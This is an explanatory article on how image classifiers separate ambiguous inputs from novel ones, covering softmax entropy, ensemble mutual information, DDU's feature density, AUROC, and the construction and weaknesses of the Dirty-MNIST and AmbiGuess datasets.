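# Experiments that test whether classifiers can tell ambiguous inputs from novel ones

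## Ambiguity, novelty and the scores meant to detect them

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They output one probability per class for each new image, and these probabilities sum to one. A network can lack a good answer because the input fits more than one class or, for an unrelated reason, because it resembles nothing in the training data. Researchers have given both kinds of input to the same classifier to test whether two separate scores can tell them apart.

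A network trained to read handwritten digits should respond differently to a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 than to a photograph of a shoe. For the scrawl, a useful output is "4 or 9, about equally likely", because software that reads postcodes can then check both candidates against a list of real ones. More training digits would not remove the ambiguity, since some people who make that mark mean a 4 and others mean a 9. For the shoe, all ten answers are wrong, so the network should reject the image or pass it to a person. Here more data would help, because the network could learn to recognize shoes if it had enough examples and an eleventh class for them.

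*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) identifies two settings where confusing ambiguous inputs with novel ones causes practical problems. In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled images that a human expert should label next, and it wastes the expert's time if it keeps picking illegible scrawls. A filter for foreign inputs that makes this mistake throws out untidy digits that belong to the task.

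The scrawl is an *ambiguous* input because it is of a familiar kind but has more than one plausible label. The shoe is a *novel* input, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) in the literature. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data and include both clean and ambiguous digits. These inputs involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain with unlimited training data. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge. It is high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and retraining the model with that input added to the set reduces it.

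Aleatoric uncertainty describes how the labels spread when the data source produces a given input x, and that spread is p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x). If the source never produces x, then p(x) is zero and the fraction is undefined. Mukhoti and colleagues note in a footnote that entropy is undefined as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty for such an input. We can ask how often a scrawl of this shape is a 4, but the question has no answer for the shoe, because the people who write digits never produce shoes. A score for ambiguity therefore has a correct value only on ID inputs, and the number it gives for the shoe is neither right nor wrong as a measure of ambiguity.

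### Entropy, with one network and with several

The simplest score uses the output probabilities of one network. The final step of the network, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities p(c) for the classes c, and the *softmax entropy* measures how widely they spread:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all classes c.

The entropy is 0 if one class has probability 1. It is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if 4 and 9 each have probability 0.5. Its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.303 nats, when all ten digits are equally probable.

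Softmax entropy is meaningful for the scrawl because the network has trained on similar marks with both labels, and it does best on them by dividing its probability between the two. Training does not determine the output for the shoe. The network may call it a 2 with probability 0.99 or give all ten digits equal probability. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes the standard complaint that a softmax layer can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but does not on its own become less confident far from the training data.

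Several networks give more to work with. Suppose M networks have learned the same task from the same data, each from a different random starting point. (A group of this sort is called a deep ensemble.) For one input, write p₁, …, p_M for their outputs and p̄ for the average of those outputs. The *predictive entropy* is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). The *mutual information*, or MI, subtracts from it the average of the individual entropies:

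MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), summed over the networks m.

Moving one term across gives the identity on which much of this field rests:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + MI

total uncertainty = aleatoric part + epistemic part.

A case with two classes and two networks shows what the subtraction does.

| Output of network A | Output of network B | Predictive entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric part) | MI (epistemic part) |
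|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The averaged output is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so predictive entropy cannot distinguish the rows. In the first row both networks give even odds, so they agree completely and MI is 0. In the second row each network is certain but they predict different classes, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The third row lies in between. The same reasoning holds for any number of classes K. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that MI is zero when the networks' outputs agree and reaches its maximum of log K when each network is certain and their answers are spread evenly over all the classes.

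Ideally, the scrawl produces something like the first row and the shoe something like the second. Networks trained on many half-4, half-9 marks should all learn to split their probability between the two digits, whereas each network extrapolates to the shoe in a different, arbitrary way. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Oxford group's paper, includes a small demonstration with single-number inputs labelled 0 or 1. Both labels occur for inputs between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, and the stretch from −2 to 2 counts as novel. Five networks trained on these data all had high softmax entropy in the two ambiguous bands. Between −2 and 2 their predictions differed, and the entropy of any one network could be anywhere from low to high. Predictive entropy was high in both the ambiguous bands and the novel stretch, but MI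 was high only in the novel stretch.

The second row of the table also shows why one network's entropy is a poor detector of novelty. Network A alone has an entropy of 0 on an input on which the two networks disagree completely. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a more general result. If two inputs have about the same predictive entropy but the ensemble's MI is clearly higher for the first, then by the identity the average entropy must be lower for the first. At least one member must therefore have lower entropy on the first input, and that network ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. The better MI detects novelty, the less reliable the softmax entropy of a randomly chosen member is.

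The identity always holds, because MI is defined as the predictive entropy minus the average entropy. Calling the average entropy "aleatoric" and MI "epistemic" is an interpretation, and Mukhoti and colleagues limit the first label to ID inputs. If every network in an ensemble spread its probability evenly over the ten digits when shown the shoe, the average entropy would be 2.303, MI would be 0, and the shoe would be classed as a very ambiguous digit. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

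*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects to MI as a measure of ignorance, even when the networks behave as intended. It considers a learner that has seen no data and treats every probability of class 1, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This learner is about as ignorant as possible, so its epistemic uncertainty should be very high. For two classes, though, its MI is only 0.193 nats and its average entropy is 0.5, so the formula counts most of its uncertainty as aleatoric. Two networks that are each certain of a different class get an MI of 0.693. The paper concludes that MI measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. This matters less for the experiments described here, which ask whether a score ranks shoes above scrawls, because a measure of conflict could still do that. But it weakens any claim that a given MI value measures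 how much the model has left to learn.

### Feature density

Running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one. A second family of scores uses the internal representation of a single network instead. Just before the softmax, the last convolutional layer outputs a list of numbers for each image, called its *features*. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so the training images of one class tend to form a cloud. These scores measure how far a new image's features are from all the clouds.

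Mukhoti and colleagues do it as follows. After training has finished, they run every training image through the network once and store the features. For each class c they compute the mean μ(c) of the features, their covariance Σ(c), which describes the shape and width of the cloud, and the share π(c) of training images that belong to the class. Mean and covariance define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density in many dimensions. For a new image with features z, the *feature density* is the sum of the Gaussians, each weighted by its class's share:

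q(z) = Σ π(c) · N(z; μ(c), Σ(c)), summed over the classes.

A low value means z is far from every cloud. The procedure needs no examples of novel inputs because the cut-off between low and high density can come from the training images.

Density alone cannot separate a clean 4 from an ambiguous one, since both should resemble the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) therefore uses two scores, starting with density. If density is low, DDU treats the image as novel and ignores the softmax output, which is consistent with ambiguity being undefined there. If density is high, it uses softmax entropy to decide whether the image is clean or ambiguous. *probly* (2026), a recent work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes DDU as using density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

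DDU uses a softmax for class probabilities, although its Gaussians also imply them through how well each class's Gaussian accounts for z. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie generally don't give the best class probabilities. They checked this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax (95.86% against 95.98%), but their calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a classifier assigns to its predictions and how often they are right, was 4.13 against 2.29.

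Distance from the training data can also fail to separate novel inputs from ambiguous ones. An older method, DUQ, represents each class by a central point and scores an input by its closeness to the nearest one. Mukhoti and colleagues note that this score decays exponentially with distance, so an ambiguous input, which lies between two central points, seems far from both and looks as uncertain as a novel one. DDU's Gaussians could have the same problem if the training set contained no ambiguous images, because ambiguous training images stretch the Gaussians towards the region between two classes.

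Using features introduces the problem of *feature collapse*, in which a network may discard information that does not help it tell its own classes apart. A shoe can then end up with the same features as some digit, so its density looks normal. Spectral normalization is meant to prevent this by dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Combined with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, it limits the learned change in each block, so that different inputs stay apart and similar inputs stay close.

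In practice, most of the benefit seems to come from the residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how reliably density separated CIFAR-10 images from novel inputs, which were photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A network with residual connections scored 96.08 without spectral normalization and 97.86 with it. VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, scored 89.25 without spectral normalization and 89.62 with it. The two designs differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also attributes most of the reduction in collapse to residual connections.

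By definition, the epistemic score should fall as training data grows and the aleatoric score should stay the same. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and averaged each score over the test images. The log of the feature density rose from about −1,715 to −1,290 and then −325, meaning the test images became more familiar. The MI of a five-network ensemble fell from 0.457 to 0.225 and then 0.048. Softmax entropy showed no clear trend, going from 0.319 to 0.231 to 0.275. These results match the expected pattern, but they cover only three training sizes, and test-set averages do not show that a score is right about any particular image.

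### AUROC and rank correlation

The scale from 50 to 100 in the house-number comparison is the AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly drawn novel input scores higher than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three novel inputs score 5, 7 and 9 and three ID inputs score 2, 4 and 6, the novel input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for ID inputs. Papers often multiply the AUROC by 100.

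AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUROC covers all thresholds, so computing it doesn't require choosing one, and a score can have an excellent AUROC even if its raw values mean nothing by themselves. The AUROC depends on the make-up of both groups of inputs as well as on the score.

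AUROC needs two groups, but ambiguity often comes in degrees, so researchers measure it with *rank correlation*, which compares how two scores order the same inputs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. One common version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of inputs that both scores put in the same order, subtracts the pairs on which they differ, and divides by the number of pairs. Another, Spearman's coefficient, replaces each score by its position in the ranking and computes an ordinary correlation between the positions. If one score orders four images A, B, C, D and another orders them A, B, D, C, then five of the six pairs agree, which makes tau 0.67. Spearman's coefficient is 0.8, so figures from the two versions are not interchangeable.

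Whether a high rank correlation between two scores is a problem depends on what they are meant to measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports values of tau from 0.85 to 0.98 between MI and a simpler measure of disagreement, the standard deviation of the predicted probability over repeated predictions. Both are meant to measure the same thing, so the agreement is reassuring because the study's conclusions do not depend on which one was used. The same correlation between an ambiguity score and a novelty score would be a worrying sign that the two carry nearly the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two components of the entropy identity for every method of that type they tried on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

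### Why clean test sets hide the confusion

For years, the standard test of a novelty score was to train a classifier on one clean dataset, mix that dataset's test images with images from another, and compute the AUROC. A score that cannot distinguish ambiguity from novelty can do very well on this test. If nearly all the in-distribution images are clean, their total entropy is low, so high total entropy indicates novelty. Mukhoti and colleagues make the general point that predictive entropy is a good measure of one kind of uncertainty when the other is already known to be low.

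Suppose, as an idealized case, that predictive entropy always ranks novel images above clean ones but ranks a novel image above an ambiguous one only half the time. If a fraction a of the ID images is ambiguous, the AUROC is 1 − a/2. The score is equally unable to separate ambiguous images from novel ones whatever the value of a, but the AUROC changes a great deal. It is 0.995 when 1% of the ID images are ambiguous, which would look nearly perfect in a results table, and 0.75 when half of them are.

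Published comparisons fit this account. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a curated set with little ambiguity, against three sources of novel images.

| Novel images | AUROC of predictive entropy | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.73 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 92.13 | 91.33 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (varied photographs) | 90.06 | 90.90 |

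Predictive entropy, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, scored slightly higher than MI in two of the three rows, and earlier studies had also found it the better of the two. This table therefore gives no reason to choose a method that separates them. It cannot prove that clean data explains the result, since MI may also do worse for other reasons, such as the rough estimate of disagreement that five networks provide. Settling the question requires a test set with both ambiguous and novel inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a digit collection that includes ambiguous images, to supply the ambiguous inputs.

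## Making images that are ambiguous but not novel

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and very few of them are ambiguous. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, Gómez and Tonella (2022) ran an ordinary classifier over the test images and inspected by eye the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. They found 18 that might be two different digits. Some of the other 282 weren't valid digits, and others were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify.

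Eighteen images are too few to test a score on, so researchers generate ambiguous images. These must be familiar to the classifier. If they were also novel, a good ambiguity score and a good novelty score would both rise on them, and researchers could not use them to tell the two scores apart.

### From mixed codes to 12,000 images

Dirty-MNIST is MNIST plus a generated set, Ambiguous-MNIST. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues published the notebook that generates Ambiguous-MNIST. The notebook starts with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together on MNIST. The encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into a code of 32 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training also pulls the codes towards a common bell-shaped distribution. This leaves few gaps between them, so a code between those of a real 4 and a real 9 often decodes to something like a digit.

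To make a candidate, the program chooses two, three or four different digit classes, takes one training image of each, and averages the images' codes with random weights that add up to one. The decoder turns the averaged code into an image. Mukhoti and colleagues also tried decoding codes drawn at random from the bell-shaped distribution, but thought the mixtures looked much better.

Many mixtures are useless because they decode to a clear digit or to a shape that isn't a digit. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of five LeNets (small convolutional networks) on ordinary MNIST and computed its predictive entropy and MI for every candidate. They kept a candidate only if its MI was at most 0.05 nats and its entropy was at least 0.05 nats. The MI limit is meant to remove shapes that aren't digits, and the entropy limit removes clear digits.

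Both limits are fairly loose. Suppose the five LeNets give a candidate probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 of being a 4, with the rest on 9. The average is 0.6 and the MI is 0.043, so the image is kept, even though one network gives 9 the higher probability and another gives 4 a probability of 0.8. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 have the same average, but their MI is 0.204, so the image is discarded. An average prediction of 99% for 4 and 1% for 9 has an entropy of 0.056, which is still high enough to pass the entropy limit and count as ambiguous.

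About 4.2 million candidates passed both limits. Most were barely ambiguous, with about 1.7 million having an entropy below 0.106, so a random sample would have been mostly clear digits. Mukhoti and colleagues instead divided the entropies from 0.05 to 1.6 into 50 bins and drew from each bin in proportion to the fifth root of its size. A bin with 32 times as many images therefore supplied only twice as many draws. They kept 6,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing.

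The result still leans towards mild ambiguity. Of the 6,024 test images drawn (later trimmed to 6,000), 43% have an entropy below 0.341, the value for a split of about 89 to 11 between two digits.

At the other end of the range, only 26 of the 4.2 million candidates have an entropy above 1.4, yet the notebook's histogram of the test draw has 156 entries above 1.406. The code samples with repetition, so the same few images must recur many times. The training images come from the same draws, so some of the most ambiguous test images are almost certainly in the training set too. These images make up under 3% of the test set, but they are the ones for which confusion with novelty matters most, and a network trained on them should treat them as more familiar than images it has not seen.

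### Ten labels for each image

A real digit has one label, the digit its writer meant. Because a decoded mixture has no writer, Mukhoti and colleagues averaged the five LeNets' predicted probabilities for it and drew ten labels at random from that average.

An image with average probabilities of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 has an entropy of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats. Ten labels drawn from these probabilities include six 4s and four 9s on average, but that exact split occurs only about a quarter of the time, and the 9s outnumber the 4s about a sixth of the time. The training set contains the image ten times, once with each drawn label. Labeling 6,000 images this way gives 60,000 image-label pairs. Dirty-MNIST combines these with MNIST's 60,000 training pairs, for a total of 120,000.

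Conflicting labels on one image sound like a defect, but they teach the network the odds. Networks of this kind usually train by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the labels are six 4s and four 9s and the network puts probability q on 4 and the rest on 9, the average loss over the ten copies is

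−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is zero where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.673, the entropy of the labels, and this is the lowest loss any output can achieve. An even split gives a loss of 0.693, and a confident answer of 0.99 for 4 gives 1.848, because the four 9s then add a large loss. A loss that is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones is called a *proper scoring rule*. Mukhoti and colleagues rely on this property when they use softmax entropy as DDU's score for ambiguity.

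With only ten labels for an image, the network is pulled towards whatever ratio was drawn, which may be five to five or seven to three. The same weights also have to fit thousands of similar images, which should average out much of this random variation.

### Why the classifier has to train on ambiguous images

If a network has trained only on clean digits, a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 is novel to it, even if a person would immediately recognize the shape as a bad 4 or a bad 9. The network's output for that shape is an extrapolation, as it is for the shoe.

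Weiss and colleagues trained four network designs on clean MNIST alone, and again on MNIST plus ambiguous digits they had generated, each a blend of two classes. The networks' two most probable digits were the two blended ones for 32% of ambiguous test images after clean training and 95% after mixed training. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell only slightly with mixed training, from 97.42% to 96.98%. Weiss, Gómez and Tonella recommend the mixed training set for research on aleatoric uncertainty in *Mnist-Ambiguous*, the page for their digit set, because otherwise the test images cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

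Whether an ambiguous image is in-distribution therefore depends on the training set as well as the image. A network trained on thousands of shoes with random digit labels would learn to spread its probability over the ten digits when shown a shoe, so shoes would be ambiguous but familiar inputs. An experiment with generated ambiguous images can thus show whether two scores separate novelty from ambiguity that the network has trained on, but not what happens when a deployed classifier receives its first ambiguous input.

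### Weak points of Ambiguous-MNIST

Weiss and colleagues object that the construction is circular. A set chosen with the help of one method for flagging uncertain inputs may be unusually easy for similar methods and unusually hard for different ones. MI was used to select the familiar candidates for Ambiguous-MNIST, so the set is short of ambiguous images on which MI would wrongly have indicated novelty. Entropy was used to select the ambiguous ones, and softmax entropy is also DDU's ambiguity score. Mukhoti and colleagues trained new networks for their experiments, so the five LeNets used for selection were not tested on the images they had helped select. But many of the same images are probably easy for new networks trained on the same digits.

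The comparison between clean and mixed training gives some support to this worry. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the four designs were 65% accurate after clean training and 72% accurate after mixed training, and the share of images whose label was among the top two answers rose from 85% to 91%. On the digits that Weiss and colleagues generated without such a filter, that share rose much further, from 64% to 98%. Ambiguous-MNIST is less foreign to clean-trained networks, as expected after filtering by such networks. Its milder ambiguity probably contributes as well.

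The label odds also come from five LeNets that had never trained on an ambiguous digit. An image counts as 60% likely to be a 4 if that was their average prediction. A person might see an obvious 4 in the same image, or a squiggle. The images were meant to be recognizable to people as digits without it being certain which digit, but the notebook doesn't include a test with people.

An advantage of drawing labels at random from the ensemble's prediction is that p(y|x) is known exactly for every image, which is almost never true of real data. The data loader by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues includes a variant that returns these probabilities instead of the drawn labels, so a researcher can check an ambiguity score against the exact values. These probabilities describe the dataset's labels and may not match how people would label the same images, which later work addresses with human labellers.

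Weiss and colleagues also found that 37% of the images in Ambiguous-MNIST have unambiguous labels. The loose entropy limit probably explains most of this. When the odds are 98 to 2, ten draws give ten identical labels 82% of the time. If we treat every image in the notebook's histogram as a split between two digits, roughly 30% of the test images should have ten identical labels.

#### Smoothness, and the missing control

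A VAE generated all the ambiguous images in Dirty-MNIST, and its strokes tend to be softer and smoother than pen strokes. The clean images are all scans of handwriting, so a network could learn to spread its probability across classes whenever an image looks smooth, regardless of the digit's shape. Its softmax entropy would then separate the ambiguous half from the clean half by smoothness rather than ambiguity. Feature density could be affected too, because the VAE's images might form their own tight cluster in feature space.

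One could settle much of this by passing ordinary, unambiguous digits through the same VAE, giving each its one correct label, and checking whether the network treats the results as clean. Mukhoti and colleagues had the images for this control, since their notebook decodes all 60,000 MNIST training digits, but they used them only to adjust the brightness of the generated images. The adjustment more than halved the distance between the two brightness histograms, from 0.0058 to 0.0025 on a measure of how far pixel values must shift to turn one into the other. A histogram ignores where the pixels are, though, so the adjustment does not address smoothness. The notebook's final evaluation compares MNIST, Ambiguous-MNIST and a set of clothing images, with no clean decoded digits. Weiss and colleagues did not run the control for their own generated images either.

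The loose entropy limit happens to help here. About a sixth of the test images have an entropy below 0.147, roughly a 97-to-3 split, so the set contains smooth images with nearly certain labels. A network that treated smoothness as a sign of ambiguity would have a higher loss on such images during training. Anyone who uses the set could easily, if only partly, check for this by reporting the softmax entropy of this group separately.

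#### Noise and test-set sizes

The repeated copies cause trouble in active learning, where a program could avoid ambiguous images just by noticing duplicates. To prevent this, the loader by default adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each sample, as Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues explain in *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, the page for the software package. The notebook's training run doesn't add this noise, so results from the package and the notebook may not match exactly. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also check that the noise covers both halves of the data, since noise on the ambiguous copies alone would be another way to recognize them.

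The Dirty-MNIST test set also differs in size between the paper that introduced it and the package. In the paper, it combines 10,000 Ambiguous-MNIST images with the 10,000 from MNIST. The package has 60,000 ambiguous test items, made from 6,000 images with ten labels each, so its Dirty-MNIST test set has 70,000 items. Ambiguous items therefore make up half of the in-distribution test set in the paper and six in seven in the package, which is enough to change an AUROC computed over the whole set. The 60,000 items are also far from independent, because the ten copies of an image get nearly the same score. An error bar that treats them as 60,000 separate images would be much too narrow.

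### AmbiGuess

Weiss and colleagues built an alternative, AmbiGuess, that makes images without using an uncertainty score. It uses a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, such as 4 and 9, trained only on images of those two. A VAE trained on all ten digits may place a third class between two others in its latent space. In one that Weiss and colleagues plotted, the line from the 0s to the 7s runs through the 4s, so a point halfway along it decodes to a 4.

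The encoder turns each image into a code of two numbers. Before training, Weiss and colleagues choose a target cluster of codes for each class, for example one around (−3, 0) for 4s and another around (3, 0) for 9s. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's codes from points drawn from these target clusters, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't tell from those points. The codes end up in two clusters with very little between them, and points near (0, 0) decode to shapes that are part 4 and part 9.

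The discriminator also supplies the label probabilities. For any point it outputs one value for 4 and one for 9, and dividing each by their sum gives the probability of that digit. Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders per pair and discarded those whose discriminator could still distinguish codes from target points, or gave the higher value to the wrong digit on more than a tenth of ordinary images. They sampled more heavily where a small change in the code changes the image a lot, which makes the images more varied.

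Finally, they dropped any test image whose two probabilities differed by more than 0.25, so the most uneven split allowed was 62.5% to 37.5%. For training images the limit was 0.4, which allowed splits up to 70% to 30%. The result was 20,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, and the same numbers for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing, shoes and bags.

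All the AmbiGuess test images are thus close to an even split, whereas Ambiguous-MNIST runs from nearly clear digits to ones with several candidates. AmbiGuess suits a yes-or-no test of whether a score detects ambiguity, but it is little use for testing whether the score measures the degree of ambiguity correctly. Weiss and colleagues also cite its higher average softmax entropy as an advantage, 1.22 against 0.88 for Ambiguous-MNIST. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The average of 1.22 is above both figures, so the networks spread some probability over digits that the labels rule out, and a higher average is not clearly better here.

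AmbiGuess avoids the circular filter but has the other weaknesses. Its images come from a decoder and its odds from a neural network. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random images per set and judged only a few of the digits bad. One of these was an image most people would call a plain 0, but the discriminator rated a 1 as likely because of a barely visible slanted line. Real clothes cannot be ambiguous between most pairs of classes, so many of the Fashion-MNIST images are overlays, such as a shoe merged with a bag. Weiss and colleagues leave a proper study with human viewers to future work.

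Users of the digit set should also check their files, because in September 2024 the loading script by Weiss, Gómez and Tonella pointed both the training and test splits to the test file. A network trained and tested through that script is therefore tested on the same images it was trained on. This probably didn't affect the published results, because the paper reports a separate training set of 20,000 images.

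### Sixteen methods on ambiguous and novel images

Weiss and colleagues used AmbiGuess to compare 16 supervisors, which are methods that flag inputs a network is likely to get wrong. They trained four network designs on mixed data, five times each, and measured how well each supervisor separated ordinary test images from each of four groups: ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial and invalid images. Adversarial images are altered slightly to fool the network, and invalid images are clothing shown to a digit classifier or digits shown to a clothing classifier. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the supervisors on three of the groups.

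| Method | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: corrupted | Digits: invalid | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: corrupted | Clothing: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy, 20 networks | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| MI, 20 networks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
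| LSA | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

MDSA measures how far an input's internal activations are from those of the training images in the predicted class, so it is closely related to feature density. LSA estimates the density of training activations around the input's. The autoencoder method flags images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

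Softmax entropy was excellent on ambiguous images and mediocre on invalid ones, and MDSA was the reverse. On adversarial digits, softmax entropy reached 0.79 and MDSA 0.94. Weiss and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all the problem groups and that developers need several. This fits DDU's use of two scores, although DDU was not among the 16 methods compared because each had to return a single score.

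LSA's AUROC of 0.17 means that it rated an ambiguous digit as *more* familiar than an ordinary one in 83% of pairs. Weiss and colleagues say the low figures for MDSA and LSA show that these methods detect only novelty, but a score unaffected by ambiguity would have an AUROC near 0.5. One plausible cause of the low figures is that the ambiguous test images came from the same generators as 20,000 of the training images, whereas every ordinary test digit is new handwriting. If so, the two groups differ in more than ambiguity, which is the same problem that smoothness raises. Clean decoded digits would help to settle this too.

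MI, the ensemble's novelty score, ranked ambiguous digits above ordinary ones in 84% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.84), and it ranked corrupted digits above ordinary ones equally often. The ambiguous digits scored this high even though the networks had trained on ambiguous images, which should have made them agree. On clothing images, the AUROC was only 0.57. A high AUROC can come from tiny differences, because the MI of a clean digit is usually close to zero and slight disagreement between the networks is enough to give an ambiguous digit a higher score. The study compares ambiguous and novel images only with ordinary ones, so it does not measure how often MI, or any of the other 15 methods, ranks a novel image above an ambiguous one.

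## The Dirty-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiment

Mukhoti and colleagues compared ambiguous images with novel ones directly by training networks on Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary digits and half ambiguous digits generated by a VAE. They then tested the networks on 10,000 clean digits, 10,000 ambiguous digits, and Fashion-MNIST, whose clothes, shoes and bags never appeared in training. A good ambiguity score should be high for the ambiguous digits and low for the clean ones, and a good novelty score should be high only for the Fashion-MNIST images.

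The experiment used three networks: LeNet, the deeper VGG-16, and ResNet-18, which has residual connections and was modified with spectral normalization. All three had the same training schedule of 50 passes through the data.

### The decision rule

DDU turns one trained network into a procedure with three possible verdicts:

1. Train the network and fit the class Gaussians to its features.
2. Compute the feature density and softmax entropy of the training images, and use these values to choose a cut-off for each score.
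3. For a new image, compute the feature density. If it is below the cut-off, the image is novel and the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise, compute the softmax entropy. If it is high the image is ambiguous, and if it is low the image is clean.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) wrote the rule as an algorithm with these three outcomes in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*.

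The description of the rule contains two errors that matter to anyone implementing it. Mukhoti and colleagues define novel images as those with a density "lower than 99% quantile", which, taken literally, would reject 99 of every 100 training images. They presumably mean the density that 99% of the training images exceed. Their Python pseudo-code also reverses the comparison, labelling an input novel when its log density is *above* the threshold, so it would reject familiar digits and accept shoes.

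With the cut-off at the lowest 1% of training densities, DDU should reject about 1% of new digits, or 200 of the 20,000 in the test set. The actual figure may be higher, since a network usually fits its training images a little better than new ones.

The entropy cut-off is harder to choose because ambiguity comes in degrees. With a cut-off of 0.5 nats, a digit with odds of 90 to 10 would count as clean, although one writer in ten would have meant a different digit. The published results don't depend on a cut-off because they give a separate AUROC for each score, not the share of images that get the right verdict.

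### Density separated the clothing from the digits in one network

The table gives the CVPR results, with each AUROC multiplied by 100. The AUROCs are for separating Fashion-MNIST from the whole Dirty-MNIST test set, and the calibration error is for Dirty-MNIST alone.

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23 | 71.41 | 2.22 |
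| VGG-16 | 84.04 | 89.01 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.01 | 99.91 | 2.34 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well in all three networks. In roughly one pair in six, the digit had a higher entropy than the item of clothing. Feature density was worse than entropy in LeNet, somewhat better in VGG-16 and nearly perfect in ResNet-18.

These figures pool clean and ambiguous digits, but they also put a lower bound on the AUROC against ambiguous digits alone. The two kinds are equally numerous, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each. Neither can exceed 100, so ResNet-18's density, with a pooled AUROC of 99.91, must have scored at least 99.82 against ambiguous digits. The same network's entropy had a pooled AUROC of only 83.01, so if it ranked clothing above clean digits every time, it would rank clothing above ambiguous digits in only 66% of pairs.

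In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues reported a density AUROC of 99.82 and an entropy AUROC of 84.44 for ResNet-18, both close to the values in the later CVPR version. LeNet's density AUROC was 81.27, ten points higher than in the CVPR version, and the 2021 table did not include VGG-16. Neither table has error bars, although the CIFAR-10 results in the CVPR version are averages over 25 runs, so LeNet's density score is a rough figure. The ranking of the networks doesn't depend on it, since ResNet-18 is far ahead in both versions.

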